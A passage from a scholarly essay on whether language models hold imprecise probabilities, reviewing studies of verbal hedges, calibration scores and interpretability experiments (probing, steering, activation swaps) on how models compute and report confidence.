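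All three views predict these results. On the set view and the precise view, a model must have learned what "likely" means in order to report a credence with it. On the learned-talk view, it would have learned that meaning from human text. A translator can know that "likely" means about 70 percent without having any opinion about the company. The scatter in a model's numbers for "possible" isn't evidence of imprecise credence either, because the question is about a word with more than one common use, not about an uncertain event. Because every prompt required a single whole number, the experiment doesn't show how wide a model's own curve for each word would be.

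### Knowing the words and using them

A model can also translate a hedge into a probability correctly but use it badly in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer quiz, science and mathematics questions with hedges, then fitted a number to each hedge so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted value for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 in a table of human meanings. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 in the table, and was well below the 0.71 fitted to "I think".

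Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and it did fairly well on the round trip. The contrast is suggestive, but the fitted numbers measure accuracy, not credence. If GPT-4o had a credence of 0.85 in its answers, called them "very likely" and was right 36 percent of the time, the phrase would accurately report an overconfident belief. Some of the fitted numbers are also hard to take literally. "Likely" came out at exactly 0, perhaps only because the phrase was rare in the data. Duan and colleagues warn that values for rare phrases are unstable.

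A researcher checking whether a model hedges honestly has to compare its hedges with its own uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) summarizes a method for this that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it contradicts its original answer. If the model says that a company opened in 1987 and three in ten further replies give another year, its confidence in 1987 is 0.70. A second model then reads only the wording of the original answer and estimates how probable it makes 1987 sound. The score is 1 minus the difference between the two numbers, so "It opened in 1987" scores 0.70, while "It probably opened in 1987" might score 0.98.

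A model that was consistent on most questions could get a high average just by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to every level of confidence. On this measure, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. These scores are even weaker than they look, because a model can reach them with wording that carries no information about its confidence. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds certain will score 0.50, and one that makes every claim sound like an even chance will score 0.75.

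The measure also depends on how people read hedges. A model may use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by regularly using "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated sampling, across all sentences containing a given hedge. They then checked whether that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions, and whether the hedges ranked in the same order across question sets. A ranking score of 1 means the order was identical, and 0 means it was unrelated.

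| Model | Error on similar questions | Error on a different question set | Order score, counting plain statements | Order score, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The last two columns are the most informative. When Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as a separate category, most models ranked the categories fairly consistently. Without that category, the agreement fell sharply for four of these five models. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a reasonable guide to its consistency, and a much better one than its choice of hedge.

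Larger models had smaller errors, partly because the confidence behind their hedges varied little and was therefore easy to predict. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average confidence behind different hedges varied by only about 8 percent of its mean. Some bunching is natural, because models rarely label their own answers "unlikely". But Liu and Cohan found that confidence on individual claims generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there were large differences that the hedges could have reflected.

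The errors between question sets are weaker evidence of inconsistency. Suppose someone says "likely" exactly when her credence is between 0.60 and 0.90. Most of those credences will be near 0.90 on an easy quiz and near 0.60 on a hard one, so the average behind her "likely" will shift even though her rule stays the same. Liu and Cohan found that these averages tended to rise with a model's accuracy on a question set. Near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probably" could also lower the order scores, since we wouldn't expect their ranking to be stable. Neither point explains why the hedges differ so little within one question set.

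Hedging also varies with things other than confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that models tend to favour helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. This tendency fits what post-training rewards. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A learned habit of speech would produce this pattern, as would tact in a speaker with good credences.

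Developers can improve the match between a model's hedges and its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that makes hedges substantially more faithful without reducing task accuracy. *MetaFaith* (2025) introduced prompts stating that a model has good access to its own uncertainty, and Liu and Cohan report that these bring its hedges closer to what human readers would expect. In their tests, though, the prompts made the confidence behind different hedges even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation fell from 29 to 13 percent of the mean.

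Even a perfect score would not show whether the set view or the precise view is right. The method assigns each claim one number, the share of repeated answers that agree with it, and rewards a hedge for matching that number. Two claims with 70 percent agreement should therefore get the same hedge, even if the model has strong evidence about one and almost none about the other. Training on this target could make hedges reflect consistency more accurately while removing any information they gave about how much evidence the model had.

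### Same estimate, different evidence

A more informative approach is to apply the fixed-midpoint test to words and check whether the model's phrasing changes with the weight of evidence while its best single estimate stays the same.

One version of the test is easy to run because models, oddly, translate "possible" as about 51 percent on average, and "even chance" as about 50. For the median person, "possible" covers a range of more than 50 points, while "tossup", which is close in meaning to "even chance", covers almost none. A model whose credence was just 0.50 would have little reason to prefer either phrase. On the set view, it should use "even chance" for the well-tested coin and "possible" for the untested one.

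The test should also cover estimates away from one half, where "I have no idea" is a less obvious reply. A researcher could tell the model that 8 of 10 companies like this one survived, or that 74 of 98 did. Someone who began by treating every survival rate as equally likely would have a credence of 0.75 in both cases. The researcher would first check that the model's own estimates matched by asking for a single probability in separate conversations. She would also ask for the lowest, best and highest probability that each phrase could describe, and use the answers to draw a curve for each phrase. Then she would have the model describe the company's chances in its own words many times, and compare the widths of the phrases it chose between the two cases.

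If the model used the phrases in the same proportions for both companies, the hedges would convey at most a single estimate. That would count against the set view's prediction about vague language, even if the model's numerical ranges narrowed as predicted. If the model chose broader phrases for the company with less evidence, a single estimate couldn't explain the choice. But as with ranges, the broader phrases might only reflect the low resilience of a precise credence.

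Imitation is harder to exclude with words than with numbers, because people choose words according to their evidence. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65 percent preferred to give their own opinions in words. Their reasons suggested that people switch to numbers when the evidence is solid or the occasion is important enough to justify the effort. A model trained on people's writing could learn to put "possibly" near phrases like "only ten companies". The researcher would need the same controls as for ranges, such as raw outcomes and irrelevant results. If the breadth of the model's phrases still followed the relevant evidence, a simple link between cues and words would not explain the pattern.

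## What has been found inside the network

Ranges, prices and hedges are outputs that more than one inner state could produce. Researchers can also examine a network's activity while it answers. They have learned a good deal this way about confidence as a single number, but very little about the width of a probability range.

### Reading, steering and swapping

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The activations for later tokens can depend on those for earlier ones, but not the reverse.

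The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher records the activations for many questions, along with something she wants to predict, such as the confidence the model then states. She finds the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts it, then tests that sum on new questions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether activity inside the network influences the confidence a model states. The researcher averages the activations from questions with high stated confidence and subtracts the average from questions with low stated confidence. The resulting list of differences is called a "direction". She then adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model handles a new question. If stated confidence rises when she adds the direction and falls when she subtracts it, activity along that direction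 influences stated confidence.

In a swap, a researcher copies the activations at one layer and token from one run of the model into another. If the second run's answer shifts towards the first's, the copied activations carried information that made the two answers differ.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all three methods to study when a model computes the confidence it states. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia, mathematics and exam questions, and repeated key experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and a reasoning model, Magistral Small 24B.

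Steering Gemma at the line break changed its confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but only at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. The rating instructions came after the line break, so they can't have affected the activations there. The model had therefore stored something about its confidence before it reached those instructions, and it retrieved this at the colon.

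Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break held only traces of the answer's content. They copied the activations at the line break from a run in which Gemma's confidence was low into one in which it was high. The rating fell, though the question and answer in the second run stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two high-confidence runs, or between two low-confidence runs, caused some disruption but no comparable shift.

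They also tested whether the rating was just a readout of the probabilities the network had assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Average word probability nevertheless separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so the extra information in the activations need not be about correctness. Some of it might reflect the topic, for example.

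These results count against the claim that verbal confidence is only a matter of phrasing. If the model only picked a suitable phrase when asked, changing the activations at the line break should not affect the confidence it reports. The results also weaken the debunking argument as applied to single numbers, because they identify an answer-specific state that helps cause the report.

These findings don't extend to ranges. The model always gave one category or one number, the steering direction ran from low confidence to high, and the probe predicted the middle of the chosen category. The procedure would treat a credence of "44 to 46 percent" and one of "30 to 60 percent" the same, as 45 percent confidence.

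The stored confidence would look more like a credence if it also guided choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 percent of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

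The direction they used was partly built to have this effect, since they derived it from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. But they had other evidence too. In all four models they analysed, the confidence a model stated in a separate run helped predict when it would decline, even after they controlled for the probabilities it gave to the options.

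### Reports that drift from the information behind them

A stated confidence can have a definite internal cause and still be badly biased. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of such a bias in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They focused on cases where the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

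Most of the inflation came from a few components in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, these were mainly feed-forward blocks (which process each token's activations separately) in the last third of the network. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which move information between tokens. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced the models' bias towards high numbers by 74 to 79 percent.

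Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the ten most important components, either by steering them away from overconfidence or by replacing their output with an average. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model and adjustment | Calibration error | Brier penalty |
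|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, moderate steering | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama, none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama, replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

A model could reach a calibration error of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but those ratings would be useless for telling good answers from bad. Replacement may have pushed Llama in that direction, since its Brier penalty was worse than with moderate steering. The gains were smaller on exam questions, where the best settings cut calibration error by about 33 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Llama.

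The overconfident components responded to whichever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct. They also sat closer to the output than the components that recall facts. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The probes' weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. The probes used activations from different prompts, which may explain part of the mismatch. But when Miao and Ungar estimated the model's likely accuracy from its activations and steered its stated confidence to match, calibration improved four- to sevenfold.

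The learned-talk view can accommodate all this if a habit of speech has its own mechanism in the network. Stated ranges could drift in the same way if, for example, one set of components widened every range about medicine while information about the strength of the evidence went unused. Ranges that did not vary with the strength of the evidence would then show that the report was faulty, not that the network lacked information about its evidence.

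### Ignorance and chance

A network that could distinguish its own lack of knowledge from chance in the question itself would have part of what an imprecise credence requires. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for this distinction in predictions of single tokens. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next token lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so no amount of learning would remove the uncertainty.

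To label examples, the researchers took tokens on which the small model LLaMA 7B was uncertain and ran the same text through a larger LLaMA model. They labeled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the larger model was nearly certain, and as chance if the larger model was about equally uncertain. A linear probe on the small model's activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles and about 0.8 on computer code. The comparison covered only tokens with similar total uncertainty, and the amount of uncertainty alone gave an AUROC of 0.54.

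That control resembles the fixed-midpoint test, which makes the result unusually relevant. The result is limited, though, because larger models also lack information about many things and the main test left out intermediate cases. Including those cases lowered accuracy from about 85 to 75 percent when the larger model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needed no probe. They put a possible next token in the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model copied it, on the theory that a model should be more likely to copy the hint when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This worked moderately well for LLaMA, with an AUROC of around 0.7, but failed for the Pythia family of models.

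Someone with precise credences can also be ignorant in this sense, so ignorance isn't the same as the width of a credence range. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to divide uncertainty into chance and ignorance. Chance is the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which hypothesis was true, and ignorance is the rest. The person who spreads her credence evenly over an untested coin's possible biases has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. Her total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is chance and 0.28 is ignorance. For a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, her credence is still exactly 0.5 and her total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but less than 0.001 bits of it is ignorance.

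The boundary between chance and ignorance also depends on what information is available. A company's survival may look like chance to someone who knows only its age, but once that person sees its accounts, some of that uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance. Liang and colleagues note that several researchers reject the standard division for language models, partly because it requires a probability distribution over the network's enormous number of parameters.

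Later work has looked for more specific kinds of doubt. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built four directions in models such as Gemma 4 31B, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Steering along them could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. The direction for missing information is the most promising candidate for the width of a credence range, but Braun and colleagues built all four from words that express doubt or certainty, and steering reduced confidence instead of widening a range around a fixed midpoint. Such concepts are also hard to separate. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) steers models along a direction for ambiguity, but according to its limitations section, the work did not compare ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty.

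Researchers have found one internal spread, but it is a spread over quantities. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*) gave Llama 2 7B sequences of numbers to continue. Their probes used the model's activations alone, before it had written a digit, to predict intervals meant to contain 90 percent of the numbers it would produce. The intervals contained about 91 percent. A single precise probability distribution, such as the bell curve for the distance between two towns, also has this kind of spread, so the result does not by itself show imprecise credence.

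### A direction for hedged wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that controls how much they hedge, reported in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations on questions the model had answered with strong hedges to activations on questions it had answered plainly. Adding the difference to a model's activations made its answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

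The models' hedging only loosely matched how inconsistent their answers were. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured their spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this spread and the strength of the hedges was 0.59 on one question set, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on PopQA. The last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the model declined to answer 43 percent of the PopQA questions, and repeated replies of "I don't know" are strongly hedged but have no spread. The 70-billion-parameter version declined only 14 percent, and its correlation was 0.59.

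This direction doesn't measure the width of a probability range either. Ji and colleagues define the strength of a hedge as 1 minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it. "It's an even chance" and "I have no idea" could both leave a listener at 0.5, so they would get the same score.

### What an internal width would have to do

Three conditions would identify an internal correlate of range width. Changing it should change the width of a stated range without moving the midpoint. It should respond to the amount of evidence. It should also affect the model's buying and selling prices, even in conversations where no one mentions a range.

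Suppose a model gives a company a 44 to 46 percent chance of survival, and a researcher turns up some internal quantity. The effects depend on what the quantity represents:

| What the quantity represents | Stated range becomes | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a credal set | 30 to 60 percent | falls to $0.30 | rises to $0.60 |
| How easily a precise credence would change | 30 to 60 percent | stays at $0.45 | stays at $0.45 |
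| A habit of sounding modest | 30 to 60 percent | no change | no change |
| Confidence in survival | 59 to 61 percent | rises | rises |

The prices in the first row apply if the model follows maximin. Under Levi's rule, it would instead be willing to buy or sell at any price between $0.30 and $0.60.

The first condition rules out the confidence directions that researchers have already found, and the second rules out a habit of sounding modest regardless of the evidence. In the fixed-midpoint test, the quantity should be higher for the shorter series of tosses, and extra tosses of some other coin shouldn't affect it. Resilience could meet both conditions, so the third is essential.

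A good first experiment would be to copy activations from a run with five heads in ten tosses into a run with 50 in 100, just before the model states its range. On Walley's model with s = 2, the range should widen from about 49 to 51 percent to about 42 to 58 percent, still centred on one half. The researcher should search both before and while the model writes its answer, because Li and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that open models recover the weight of evidence by rereading the text. The network might not store the width itself. If it stored the lower and upper probabilities separately, lowering the first and raising the second by the same amount would widen the range without moving its centre.

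Fragility under steering would be a poor measure of imprecise credence. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) treats an answer as uncertain if a small push to the activations is enough to reverse it. But suppose a model is asked whether heads is more likely than tails for a coin that landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Even the slightest push might reverse its answer, because its credence in heads is close to 50%, where the answer changes, however strong the evidence is.

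### Whether belief needs an inner quantity

Interpretationists would say that a model could have an imprecise credence without any internal quantity representing the width of its probability range, as long as a credal set fits its behaviour better than any single credence does. Giustinelli and colleagues concluded that many people had imprecise credences about dementia without looking for such a quantity in their brains. In their study of declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues also describe confidence by its function and make no claim about how a network implements it.

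There is also a practical reason not to conclude much from one failed search, even if beliefs are inner representations. Researchers usually use probes and steering to look for one direction, but many overlapping processes might produce a model's ranges. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the main route to a rating in the cases they studied, but not necessarily the only one.

This reply removes the need for an inner quantity, but the model's prices and choices still have to fit the range. Internal evidence could also matter to an interpretationist. If a few components were found to write "30 to 60 percent" whenever a prompt mentioned a young company, whatever the evidence, they would explain the range better than any belief would. The range would then fail the condition that Dennett uses to exclude thermometers.
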